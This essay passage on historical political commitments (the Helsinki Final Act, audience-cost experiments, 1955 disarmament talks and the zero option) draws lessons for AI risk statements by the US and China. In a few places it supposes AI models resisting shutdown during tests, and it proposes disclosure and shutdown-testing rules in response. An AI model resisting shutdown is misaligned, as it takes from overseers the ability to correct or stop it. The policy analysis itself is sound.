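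The Madrid meeting lasted almost three years, from November 1980 to September 1983, through the Afghan war, martial law in Poland and the shooting down of a Korean airliner. Adamishin, then head of a Foreign Ministry department, recalls that the Americans were ready to end it with a bare statement that the parties had failed to agree, and that Gromyko, the foreign minister, seemed willing to accept. Adamishin feared that the Soviet Union would lose the European disarmament conference it had wanted for years, so without telling Gromyko he went to an aide of Andropov, by then the Soviet leader. Gromyko changed course. Soviet officials had often asked themselves why they should continue a process that "only brought problems" now that the frontiers were safe, but they stayed in it for the disarmament conference.

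To win Western consent to that conference, Moscow also gave ground on disputed questions such as family reunification, overriding the objections of East Germany, which was struggling with a flood of exit applications. In the concluding document, governments agreed that they would normally decide within six months on requests to join relatives or marry abroad. This was far more precise than the Final Act's "positive and humanitarian spirit" and left less room for excuses. The commitment is a fair example of pressure working on an unwilling government, though it took eight years and a separate inducement. It also changed very little at first, as the emigration figures show. The delegates scheduled further meetings on human rights in Ottawa in 1985 and on human contacts in Bern in 1986.

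Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for twenty months when the Vienna meeting opened in November 1986. That December he let Sakharov return to Moscow from internal exile. His government pardoned many other political prisoners in 1987 and ended all jamming of foreign radio stations in 1988. Adamishin calls the end of jamming one of the Soviet concessions that made Vienna a success. When the meeting closed in January 1989, the governments affirmed everyone's right to leave any country and agreed that any of them could demand information from another about a particular human rights case. Individuals could not make such demands themselves and still had to find a government willing to act for them.

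These changes came eleven to thirteen years after the signing. By contrast, the Moscow group appeared within nine months, the US Helsinki Commission within ten, and serious public confrontation between governments after a little over two years. The Final Act therefore changed what people said about the Soviet Union much sooner than it changed what the Soviet Union did. The long delay also gave other causes time to intervene. By 1986 the Soviet Union was losing a war, its economy was failing and it had a new leader.

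### Thomas's "Helsinki effect" and the "Helsinki myth"

The political scientist Daniel Thomas makes the best-known case that the words mattered. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), he argues that the human rights norms established in the Final Act "contributed directly to the demise of communism" in the Eastern bloc. In his account, the agreement changed the agenda of East-West relations and gave opposition forces a common platform around which to mobilise. The norms thereby undermined one-party rule and "contributed significantly" to the largely peaceful and democratic changes of 1989 and to the end of the Cold War. His publisher adds that he argues this "without downplaying other factors".

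Thomas therefore does not claim that the Final Act brought down communism by itself, or that the same governments would have survived without it. His argument holds if the changes would otherwise have come later or more violently. This makes it easier to believe but harder to test, because we can't observe how much the other factors would have achieved without the Act.

Timothy Garton Ash, a British historian who knew many of the dissidents, calls the transforming power of the CSCE a "Helsinki myth" constructed afterwards. As Peter and Wentker summarise his view, the upheavals came from economic and social conditions inside the communist countries and from the courage of the opposition there, while Western policy played a secondary or even tertiary role. He is probably right about the order of importance, but his argument treats the dissidents and the Final Act as separate causes, when some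 of the dissidents were using the Final Act.

In *The Final Act* (2018), Michael Morgan gave the agreement a larger place in history than Thomas did. He argued that it "established the rules for revising" the status quo instead of cementing it. Sempa, reviewing the book, thought Morgan had exaggerated the agreement's significance, as authors tend to do after years of work on a subject.

Economic decline is the most serious rival explanation. Communist governments had borrowed heavily from Western banks to avoid reforms they feared would weaken their control. Bencsik (2025) argues that the opposition groups that appeared after Helsinki were relatively easy to suppress, at least in states without large debts, where Western lenders could not demand better behaviour in return for more credit. Selvage similarly argues that the KGB and its East German counterpart could crush groups at home but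 did not do so completely, because their governments needed Western money and arms agreements, which campaigners abroad kept linking to human rights. He calls the result "transformation by linkage".

If Bencsik and Selvage are right, most of the pressure on Moscow and its allies was financial. But bankers alone would not have asked for Orlov's release. Campaigners and officials had to decide which demands to attach to the credit, and the Final Act gave them a list of commitments that every European communist government except Albania's had signed. Debt raised *h*, the loss Moscow and its allies faced if they were exposed without an excuse. The Final Act weakened their excuse that such demands were foreign impositions.

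Albania and Romania offer a crude check on the stronger versions of Thomas's claim. They show that a communist government could fall without having signed the Final Act, and that signing it did not guarantee a peaceful fall. Albania was the only European state that stayed out of the CSCE, and its communists still lost power by 1992, though only after their neighbours had set the example. Romania had signed the Final Act and published it in full, but its security forces fired on demonstrators in December 1989.

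Adamishin, who handled human rights at the Foreign Ministry from 1986, insists that Gorbachev's reforms were "our own initiative, and we did not need any impulses from the outside". The historian Oliver Bange thinks that Gorbachev's government made human rights concessions in exchange for military security, and that East German security officials saw this as a sell-out. On either account, Gorbachev was not trapped, because he either wanted the reforms himself or was trading them for military security. In the inequality, the cost of compliance, *k*, had fallen so far that he would have complied under very little pressure.

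Defenders of the Helsinki effect reply that ideas can reach a government through its own officials. Someone had to persuade Soviet leaders that a socialist state could safely allow freer speech and emigration. By Adamishin's own account, some of Brezhnev's advisers accepted the clauses in 1975 because they hoped to use them for reform. Soviet newspapers had put "human rights" in inverted commas for years, and he remembers his colleagues dropping them after 1986. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the reformers needed nothing from outside. In *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion*, von Saal (2014) argues that the Kremlin underestimated the explosive power of the clauses, which exposed it to growing pressure to democratise.

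The Final Act also helped reformers defend their policies against colleagues who disagreed. Ian Bond observes in the Centre for European Reform's *Reliquary* (2025) that Gorbachev could present his reforms as merely keeping promises his country had made years before. Hungarian officials argued similarly in September 1989, citing international human rights commitments to justify letting East Germans cross into Austria despite a treaty with East Berlin. They already wanted to let them cross, and the commitments gave them a respectable reason, much as a merchant in Elster's account might use the landowner's principle.

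This isn't strictly rhetorical entrapment, because nobody forced an unwilling speaker to act. One generation of officials signed the commitments for tactical reasons, and a later one treated them as permission to act. The historian Wilfried Loth, whose conclusion Peter and Wentker endorse, credits Western governments with putting human rights on the international agenda and keeping communist rulers on the defensive. He also thinks the Final Act led those rulers to expand their security services. In his view, their fall became possible only once the Helsinki process had taken hold among some of the rulers themselves, above all Gorbachev.

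Daniel Fried, a former American ambassador to Poland, similarly writes in the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* that the Final Act may have "encouraged and accelerated" the trends that led to the end of communist rule, but did not cause it. The evidence supports about as much as that. Eleven years of quoting the Act to a government that wanted to resist won journalists' visas, some individual releases and a six-month rule that officials at first mostly ignored.

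### What carries over to AI statements

The American and Chinese statements about AI risk resemble the human rights clauses in that governments used general language about a shared concern while mainly pursuing something else. But Orlov had several advantages that someone quoting Xi Jinping on human control would lack.

| Condition | Helsinki | AI risk statements since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 35 governments negotiated it line by line for almost two years | Mostly speeches, plus short declarations and UN resolutions with little on loss of control |
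| Review | Fixed first meeting, then long sessions on compliance | Further summits, but no regular review of whether each government kept its word |
| Breach | A refused visa, an arrest, a jammed radio station | Hard to identify without an agreed test of "control" |
| Victims | Named people, often with relatives abroad | Perhaps nobody until an accident happens |
| Monitors | Dissidents who knew the victims | Engineers and researchers, many bound by company secrecy |
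| Main aim of the reluctant party | Recognition of frontiers, which the same text provided | Chips, markets or prestige, which the statements do not secure |

The most important difference between the Helsinki case and AI may be that broken Helsinki promises had identifiable victims. Shcharansky's wife, Avital, campaigned across the West for nine years until Moscow freed him in 1986, and politicians could meet her and repeat his name. If a government lets a company skip a shutdown test on a model that its developers cannot reliably correct, and nothing goes wrong, no one is hurt and few people will hear about it. An accident would produce victims, but by then the promise to prevent it would have failed.

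The two cases also differ in what each leader would lose by abandoning his words. Brezhnev could not easily disown Principle VII, because the same signatures supported the frontiers he cared about. That tie kept Soviet diplomats at the Belgrade and Madrid meetings. Xi could let his remarks about human control lapse without losing an agreement on chips, because no such agreement depends on them.

Some of the Soviet excuses would also work for AI commitments with little change. Soviet diplomats said that human rights meant something else under socialism, and Chinese officials could say the same of "control" in Chinese policy. Beijing's 2023 Initiative calls for both human control and respect for national sovereignty, so a Chinese diplomat could answer one principle with the other, as Soviet diplomats did. Any government that quotes a rival's words must also expect accusations about its own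 conduct, as NATO officials warned Western countries in 1975. Civil rights campaigners in the NAACP later used the United States' Helsinki commitments to challenge racial discrimination at home.

Helsinki suggests that a throwaway clause can outlast the purpose for which a government accepted it, especially if some officials agree with it and wait for a better moment. Chinese state media widely published Xi's remarks on loss of control, just as Soviet newspapers published the Final Act, and a regulator in Beijing who wants stricter testing can now cite the president. But the Soviet officials who hoped to use Principle VII waited more than a decade for a leader who agreed with them. A similar wait could be too long for AI policy, since developers release new models every few months.

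Governments could shorten the wait by promising things that outsiders can count. Orlov's group could report that a named official had refused a named person a visa on a given day. A comparable promise on AI might be to disclose every case in which a model resisted shutdown during testing, with the date, the developer and what the regulator did next.

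## Who could make a government pay at home

The Soviet dissidents who quoted the Final Act wrote to foreign governments because almost nobody at home could punish the Soviet government. An American president faces voters, Congress and the courts, and even China's leaders depend on colleagues who could in principle remove them. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic penalty a leader suffers for backing down from a public threat or promise. James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain why anyone believes a threat of war. If voters punish presidents who bluff, a president who makes a threat anyway probably means it.

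Most research on audience costs still concerns military threats in a crisis, so it is only indirect evidence about a promise to keep AI under human control.

### What the experiments found

Audience costs are hard to find in the historical record, because a leader who expects to be punished heavily for bluffing will avoid it. Researchers have therefore studied them using hypothetical crises. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave 1,127 American adults a story in which one country invades another. In one version, the president stays out from the start. In another, he threatens to send troops but does nothing when the invasion continues. American troops stay home in both versions, so the difference in approval measures the penalty for the empty threat. Approval was about 16 percentage points lower when the president made the threat, and the gap grew if he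 had escalated further before retreating.

A statement that AI must stay under human control is closer to a promise of restraint than to a threat. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested both kinds of statement in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). In 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans online, who were younger, more often male and better educated than the country as a whole. They randomly assigned these participants to six groups. Some read about a president who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. In two groups, the president changed course after receiving new information, and military experts agreed with the change.

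| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval if new information led to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would send troops if the attack continued | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | n/a |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| Would send troops if the attack continued | Sent troops | 53% | n/a |

Failing to carry out the threat lowered approval by 22 points, and breaking the promise to stay out lowered it by 12. Levy and his co-authors suggest that the threat was easier to enforce because it specified what would trigger action, while people may have understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". Most official statements on AI are at least as open-ended as that promise.

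The last column suggests that holding a government to its word is harder still when leaders can cite new information. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz introduced this excuse in a 2012 experiment, where 39 percent approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, against 33 percent for one who never got involved, a gap small enough to be chance. In the later experiment, the excuse turned the penalty for an empty threat into a 14-point gain and removed about ten of the 12 points lost by breaking the promise of restraint. Officials dealing with AI will have a steady supply of new information, since a rival's latest model or a surprising test result can justify almost any change of course.

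But nobody in these stories disputed the president's account. An opposition senator could produce an expert who said the information was old or wrong, and the excuse would then remove less of the blame.

### Promises about climate

Climate pledges are a better comparison for AI, because governments keep them by regulating industry over many years. For *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018. Some read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. The others read that it had refused to join. Everyone then chose between policies.

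Respondents chose between a 10 percent cut that would cost the average household $10 a month and a 25 percent cut that would cost $32. The pledge raised support for the larger cut from 36 to 65 percent overall, and from 24 to 50 percent among Republicans. In a follow-up experiment where the larger cut cost $128 a month, the pledge raised support for it from 19 to 45 percent, but a majority was still against it.

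The survey didn't tell respondents whether the government had meant its pledge, so the result is some of the best evidence that a public commitment can change what voters want, whatever the motive behind it. Two features of the design probably made the effect look larger than it would be in practice. The comparison group read about a government that had openly refused to make a pledge, whereas most governments without a pledge have said nothing. The survey also reminded respondents which policies would violate the pledge, which critics would have to do in real life.

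The size of the pledge mattered too. After a pledge to cut 10 percent, only 28 percent of people preferred the 25 percent cut, fewer than with no pledge. People seem to have judged the policy against the number pledged. A pledge of "human control" contains no such number, and a modest AI promise might make a modest policy look sufficient.

Tingley and Tomz's *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022) reports a related experiment with 2,884 people. It varied how far the United States kept a pledge to cut emissions by 25 percent and whether other countries criticised it. Only 17 percent of people approved when the government did nothing, 64 percent when it cut emissions by 5 percent, and 73 percent when it complied fully. A government could thus win most of the approval by making a fifth of the promised cut. Foreign criticism had little effect when the government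 did nothing or complied fully, but it lowered approval of the 5 percent cut from 64 to 42 percent. If the government apologised and promised to do better, the drop was 8 points instead of 22.

Governments are likely to respond to AI promises with partial measures of this kind, such as a small testing institute or a voluntary code. Foreign critics of the 5 percent cut could point to the missing 20 percent, but critics of a testing institute would first have to persuade people of what the government had committed to do. Tingley and Tomz also asked about approval of the government's policy, and they expect that approval of a particular politician would have changed less, because voters judge politicians on many other things.

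### Why real leaders seldom pay

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders rarely make threats as clear as those used in survey research. They prefer vague statements, such as the Eisenhower administration's promise to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", because voters can't tell whether they have been broken. If leaders need to back down, they can say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a boycott counted as the promised response.

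Snyder and Borghard also think that voters care much more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches an earlier speech. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where the public did punish a leader, it had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything, so it is difficult to tell whether people were angry about the unfulfilled threat or the weak policy.

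Don Casler and Richard Clark found similar evidence on trade disputes in *Trade Rage* (2021), which asked Americans about a president who threatened to raise tariffs. People disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down from it, presumably because they did not want the tariffs. Similarly, a voter who thinks AI rules are a mistake would be glad to see a president abandon a promise to write them.

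*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, suggests that people in surveys dislike inconsistent politicians in general and may care little about their country's reputation abroad. This weakens Fearon's theory of threats but slightly strengthens the argument that statements on AI constrain later policy, because voters who dislike inconsistency as such should also dislike broken promises about technology.

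### What American voters want from AI policy

On Snyder and Borghard's account, then, a broken AI promise will hurt a president mainly if voters already wanted the policy. Many Americans say they want AI regulated. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed about 3,100 adults in spring 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58 percent of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far.

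Neither question mentioned a downside, such as a higher bill or a lost job, and support for the climate policies fell steadily as Tingley and Tomz raised the price. "Safety and data security" covers both stolen passwords and systems that resist shutdown, so the 80 percent who favored rules would not necessarily all support a particular rule about loss of control.

Voters also have to care about the issue enough to change their vote. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned AI, while the economy, immigration and the government came up often. Someone can want AI rules and still vote for a candidate who opposes them because of the candidate's position on taxes or abortion.

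People do vote on AI when it affects them directly. In November 2025 two Republican members of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, lost their seats by wide margins after a campaign about rising bills and the power demands of data centres. This fits Snyder and Borghard's argument well, because voters punished officials for an outcome they could see on their monthly bills, and nobody needed to quote an earlier promise. The risk of losing control of AI doesn't show up on a bill, and an accident serious enough to anger voters would probably anger them whether or not the president had mentioned the danger.

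Organised groups can punish politicians even when most voters are focused on other issues, but the best-funded groups may oppose action on AI risk. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates it considered hostile to AI development.

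### Why a new president can start again

In the crisis experiments, presidents break their own promises, but in American politics the president who breaks a promise is often a successor from another party. A new president who drops a predecessor's commitment has not contradicted himself, and his voters may have chosen him partly to drop it. When Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, he kept a promise from the previous summer's Republican platform.

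Schimmelfennig's theory treats a commitment as belonging to the state, and some evidence from older, more formal agreements supports this. In a 2009 study of military alliances, Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that governments were more likely to break an alliance after a leader with a different base of support took over, but that such changes mattered much less in democracies. However, an alliance is usually a treaty, with armies that train together and legislators who voted for it. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor a speech at the UN has comparable backing in American politics.

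Party loyalty may protect even a president who breaks his own word. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck found in two large survey experiments that a president's incentives in a crisis depended heavily on party cues. Miles Evers, Aleksandr Fisher and Steven Schaaf expected that partisanship might shield Trump in particular, but their study, *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), found that Americans of both parties punished him for empty threats about as much as they punished Obama. Either president could reduce the penalty by saying backing down served America's interest. The two studies are hard to reconcile completely, but neither gives a reason to think voters would blame a president for someone else's promise.

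The constitution also bars Trump from another term, so voters could punish his party but not him. If he later proposed strict limits on American developers, his own supporters could quote his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". Pressure to be consistent can therefore also discourage a government from acting.

### What Congress and the courts can do

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature and need not explain why. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts overturn "arbitrary" decisions by federal agencies, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Act does not apply to the president.

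Repealing a regulation is harder, because the agency must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that can survive in court. The leading case on changes of position is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that a single one could break its indecency rules. The Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four. It said that an agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but does not have to prove that it is better than the old one. The agency must give a more detailed explanation if it now contradicts its own earlier factual findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

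Suppose the Commerce Department had required developers to show that their largest models could be shut down reliably, based on a finding that some models resisted shutdown in tests. A later administration could repeal the rule, but its officials would have to address that finding and consider any company that had built a testing laboratory to comply. If they ignored either, a judge could send the repeal back. The Supreme Court blocked the Trump administration on similar grounds in 2020, when it tried to end a programme that protected people who had come to the country illegally as children. The majority accepted that the administration had the power to end the programme, but found that it had not properly considered the people who had built their lives around it.

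Under *Fox*, earlier official positions therefore constrain later policy somewhat, whatever the motives of the people who adopted them. They can only cause delay and inconvenience, because a patient administration with competent lawyers can usually supply good reasons for a change. If an agency finished a rule only in the last months of a presidency, Congress can also cancel it with simple majorities in both houses and the new president's signature. An unfinished rule has no protection, and the Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government was still unfinished when Biden left office.

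Courts give much less weight to what presidents say in speeches. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), opponents of a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries quoted Trump's earlier call for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslim immigration. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, relying on the security reasons in the official order. But a year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court rejected the commerce secretary's claim that he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights. It concluded from the department's own records that this explanation was "contrived", and the administration dropped the question. The insincere statement constrained the government only because the law required the secretary to give an honest reason for a particular decision, and no law requires a president to explain why he is no longer worried about AI.

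Someone must also be able to sue. A company that has to pay for safety tests can easily show that a rule harms it, but a citizen who fears an uncontrollable AI system will struggle to show a concrete injury from the absence of a rule. Courts also seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce one. The exception is when Congress has already told an agency to act, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which has no equivalent for AI. That Act covers air pollutants that endanger the public, so in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court allowed a state threatened by rising seas to challenge the government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases.

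Congress could pass a law, which a later president could not revoke alone. Short of that, it can withhold money, demand regular reports, and call officials to explain why they departed from an earlier statement, as the US Helsinki Commission did for Soviet promises. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, so they can act together on AI. But their objections were mostly about children, artists and states' rights, and owed little to anything American diplomats had said about catastrophic risk.

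Congress's choice of witnesses may limit how hard it presses the government on AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and that participants dismissed some kinds of regulation as infeasible or even anti-American. Leach is a severe critic of the industry, and witnesses with an industry background do not always defend it. At the last hearing, former insiders, including former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, asked for more oversight. But a senator who wants to know whether the government has kept AI "under human control" will depend largely on people who work or used to work for AI companies.

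### China's elites and its public

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but they can still face audience costs. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that an autocrat's colleagues can punish him for backing down, as voters can punish an elected leader. For this to work, the colleagues must be able to act together to remove him, they must regard backing down as a failure, and foreigners must be able to see that they might remove him. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership removed him in 1964, and his retreat over Cuba was among their complaints. Weeks found that other governments resisted threats from single-party states no more often than threats from democracies, but resisted threats from personal dictatorships more often.

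China has a single ruling party, but Xi has made its government more like a personal dictatorship than it was when Weeks wrote. He abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and in October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two most senior generals under Xi. Colleagues who fear for their own careers are poorly placed to punish him for anything. Even if they could, they would punish him for neglecting AI safety only if they saw that as a failure. Politburo members would more plausibly punish him for letting China fall behind the United States.

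Foreigners may expect a dictator who doesn't follow through to lose as much support at home as a democratic leader would. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, told 1,404 Americans about a country that threatened an American military base and then did nothing. They expected the leader's approval at home to fall by about the same amount whether the country was a democracy (27 points) or a dictatorship (30 points). Americans may therefore overestimate what Xi would lose at home by breaking a promise. However, the study measured their expectations of an imaginary country, so it doesn't show whether those expectations would be right about China.

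The Chinese public can put pressure on its government mostly when the government allows it. In studying nationalist protest, Jessica Chen Weiss compared two crises with the United States. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the authorities allowed large protests and provided buses. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, they prevented protests. Weiss argues that Beijing permits demonstrations when it wants to show that compromise would be dangerous at home, and stops them when it wants room to negotiate. Nothing suggests that crowds would gather to demand safer AI, but they might well protest American chip controls, which could make it harder for Xi to keep an AI safety agreement that looked like a concession to Washington.

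Surveys in China have found some of the same reactions as in the United States. Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported in 2019 that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague threats even when the government didn't act on them, so leaders could benefit from tough talk alone. If the same is true of promises, a Chinese leader who makes a general statement about human control gains some approval at home at almost no risk.

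Leaders can also prepare an excuse for backing down. In a 2018 study, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese citizens about a hypothetical confrontation with Japan over disputed islands. The government lost less support for backing down when it appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation or accepted UN mediation. Retreating under an American threat was harder to justify. In a later experiment, *Untying Hands* (2021), Quek showed that the opposing government can also make retreat easier for a leader by offering reassurance, appealing to a norm, or making a threat of its own.

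Xi's AI statements allow for similar excuses. Chinese officials could justify dropping a safety measure by saying that development required it, since Beijing has always listed development beside safety, or that the United States had refused to slow down. The second excuse would also work for American officials, who could point to China.

### Who may quote Xi inside China

Chinese citizens sometimes hold officials to the party's words. *Rightful Resistance in Rural China* (2006), by Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li, describes how villagers used central laws and leaders' speeches against local officials who overtaxed them or rigged village elections. The villagers presented themselves as loyal to Beijing and challenged local officials rather than the central government. They did best when higher officials agreed with them and wanted to discipline the local officials.

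Officials can do the same with AI. If a regulator quotes Xi on loss of control, a company can hardly reply that he said it only for a foreign audience. Drafters of Chinese technical standards already repeat leaders' language. An insincere speech could therefore constrain ministries, provinces and companies even if it didn't constrain Xi himself. Officials who want less regulation could also quote him, since he has spoken at least as often about development.

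A small group of established experts has almost as much freedom. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Several have warned publicly about catastrophic risk. Academics of this rank are one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach the party leadership.

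Singer and his co-authors think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. The association represents China abroad. When they wrote, it had few domestic duties and did not test models itself, although some of its member institutions did. But it gave people who worry about AI an official title and more access to decision-makers, and Singer's team saw signs in a speech by Xi that the group might be influencing him. If they are right, a body that the state supported partly for show is putting some real pressure on it from within, much as a few of Brezhnev's advisers hoped the Helsinki clauses would. Others have access too, including the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, who had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the company releasing its R1 model in January 2025.

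These experts can tell the leadership that its goal of human control requires stricter testing. But they can't safely accuse it in public of breaking its word, and they would lose their influence if they tried. They also depend on Xi to keep using the phrase, because an expert who still quotes a slogan after the party has dropped it looks disloyal.

Independent critics have much less protection. In December 2012, soon after becoming party leader, Xi said in a speech that the life of the constitution lay in its implementation. Journalists at *Southern Weekly*, a newspaper in Guangzhou, quoted him accurately and respectfully in a New Year editorial that called constitutional government China's dream, but they applied his words to the party itself. Propaganda officials had the editorial rewritten as praise for the party, and some of the staff went on strike. A few months later the party circulated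 an internal directive, Document No. 9, that listed the promotion of "Western constitutional democracy" among the dangers officials must resist.

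## Whether a foreign government can hold another to its words

A foreign government can quote Xi Jinping on human control of AI without the risks that the journalists in Guangzhou ran. Unlike critics at home, it can also accept an offer that a rival made for show and expected it to refuse. The rival must then either deliver or explain why it no longer wants what it asked for.

Soviet leaders twice accepted disarmament proposals that the United States may not have meant. The United States backed out the first time, in 1955, but signed a treaty the second time, in 1987.

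### The Western proposals that Moscow accepted in 1955

In the mid-1950s, American, Soviet, British, French and Canadian diplomats discussed disarmament in a UN subcommittee. They met in private but expected the record to become public eventually. The Soviet government had long demanded an immediate ban on nuclear weapons. Western governments wanted to cut armies first and have international inspectors check every stage.

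On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation moved a long way toward the Western position. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, report that it accepted Western troop ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 for Britain and France. It also accepted a single inspection body and a British and French timetable for nuclear disarmament that Washington had not yet endorsed. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said it all looked "too good to be true". His American colleague, James Wadsworth, was "gratified" that Moscow had largely accepted Western ideas.

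The two sides still disagreed about inspection. Western governments wanted inspectors in place before each stage began, and no new stage until they had reported on the last one. Moscow wanted fixed deadlines, a list of sites inspectors could enter, and all foreign bases closed within about two years. Moscow conceded in its own text that a government could hide nuclear weapons from any inspector, so its offer may have been partly for show too.

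The Western delegations adjourned the talks on 18 May, although the Soviet delegation wanted to continue. Eight days later Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, presented a new plan to the National Security Council. Its first main point was that the United States should stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Eisenhower agreed that a ban was unlikely to remove the danger. At the Geneva summit in July, Western leaders did not mention the positions they had defended that spring, and Eisenhower proposed aerial inspection instead. On 6 September Stassen placed a "reservation" on everything the United States had proposed before the summit.

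*Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) concludes from declassified files that Washington did not want a disarmament agreement at the time. Theorists often describe arms races as a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which both sides would prefer joint disarmament to an arms race but each fears that the other will cheat. Evangelista thinks this was a case of "Deadlock", in which at least one side prefers the arms race even to a deal that both would keep. If so, Washington could safely support the Western proposals only as long as Moscow refused them.

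The United States may have honestly changed its mind. In February, three months before the Soviet move, Eisenhower had decided to appoint Stassen to review the policy. Officials also had good reason to reconsider, since even the Soviet Union now admitted that inspectors could not find hidden bombs. But even if the change was honest, the United States had dropped its public position just as the Soviet Union came close to accepting it.

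Moscow tried to make this embarrassing. In late August its radio service publicised the Soviet acceptance of British and French proposals and said it expected Western concessions, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control*. In Britain's Parliament, the Labour member William Warbey had already asked ministers to deny press reports that they had revised their policy once agreement was in sight (Hansard, 1955). By November the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, had answered that the West had made its proposals conditional on effective control, and that Moscow had not accepted that condition (Hansard, 1955).

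Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, told Stassen that the reservation was "so damaging to us in its cold war effects" that the United States should drop it (Lodge, in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*). Yet he was writing after a diplomatic victory in December, when the General Assembly voted 56 to 7 for a resolution that gave priority to Eisenhower's inspection plan. Lodge credited both the plan and the decision to mention other countries' ideas in the text. "The verbiage was harmless and brought us many votes," he wrote. He also thought that adding some limited disarmament had disposed of the Soviet charge that Washington cared only about inspection.

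So the hypocrisy did the United States real but small harm, which American diplomats reduced with a few more sentences. Moscow soon made their work easier, because in the 1956 talks the British delegate could accuse the Soviet government of abandoning parts of its own May proposal (United Nations, 1956). Secrecy also helped. In 1982 American officials refused to declassify much of a June 1955 memorandum in which the defence secretary had commented on Stassen's plan, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989.

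### The zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any city in Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 with a plan to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits. On 18 November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles.

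Washington was asking Moscow to give up weapons it already had in return for cancelling American weapons not yet deployed in Europe. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence whom Time described as the administration's most tenacious hard-liner, had championed the idea. In *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, a diplomat recalls that people saw it as "an attempt to sabotage the negotiations". According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Thomas Graham, a government arms control lawyer, later said that its purpose was to make sure the talks failed and the deployments went ahead. Other officials denied this.

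Reagan himself probably meant it. The State Department's historical series *Milestones* reports that he wanted an agreement with meaningful reductions or none at all. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he discussed abolishing them, which alarmed his allies. A president can thus sincerely announce a proposal that the official who drafted it intended as a tactic.

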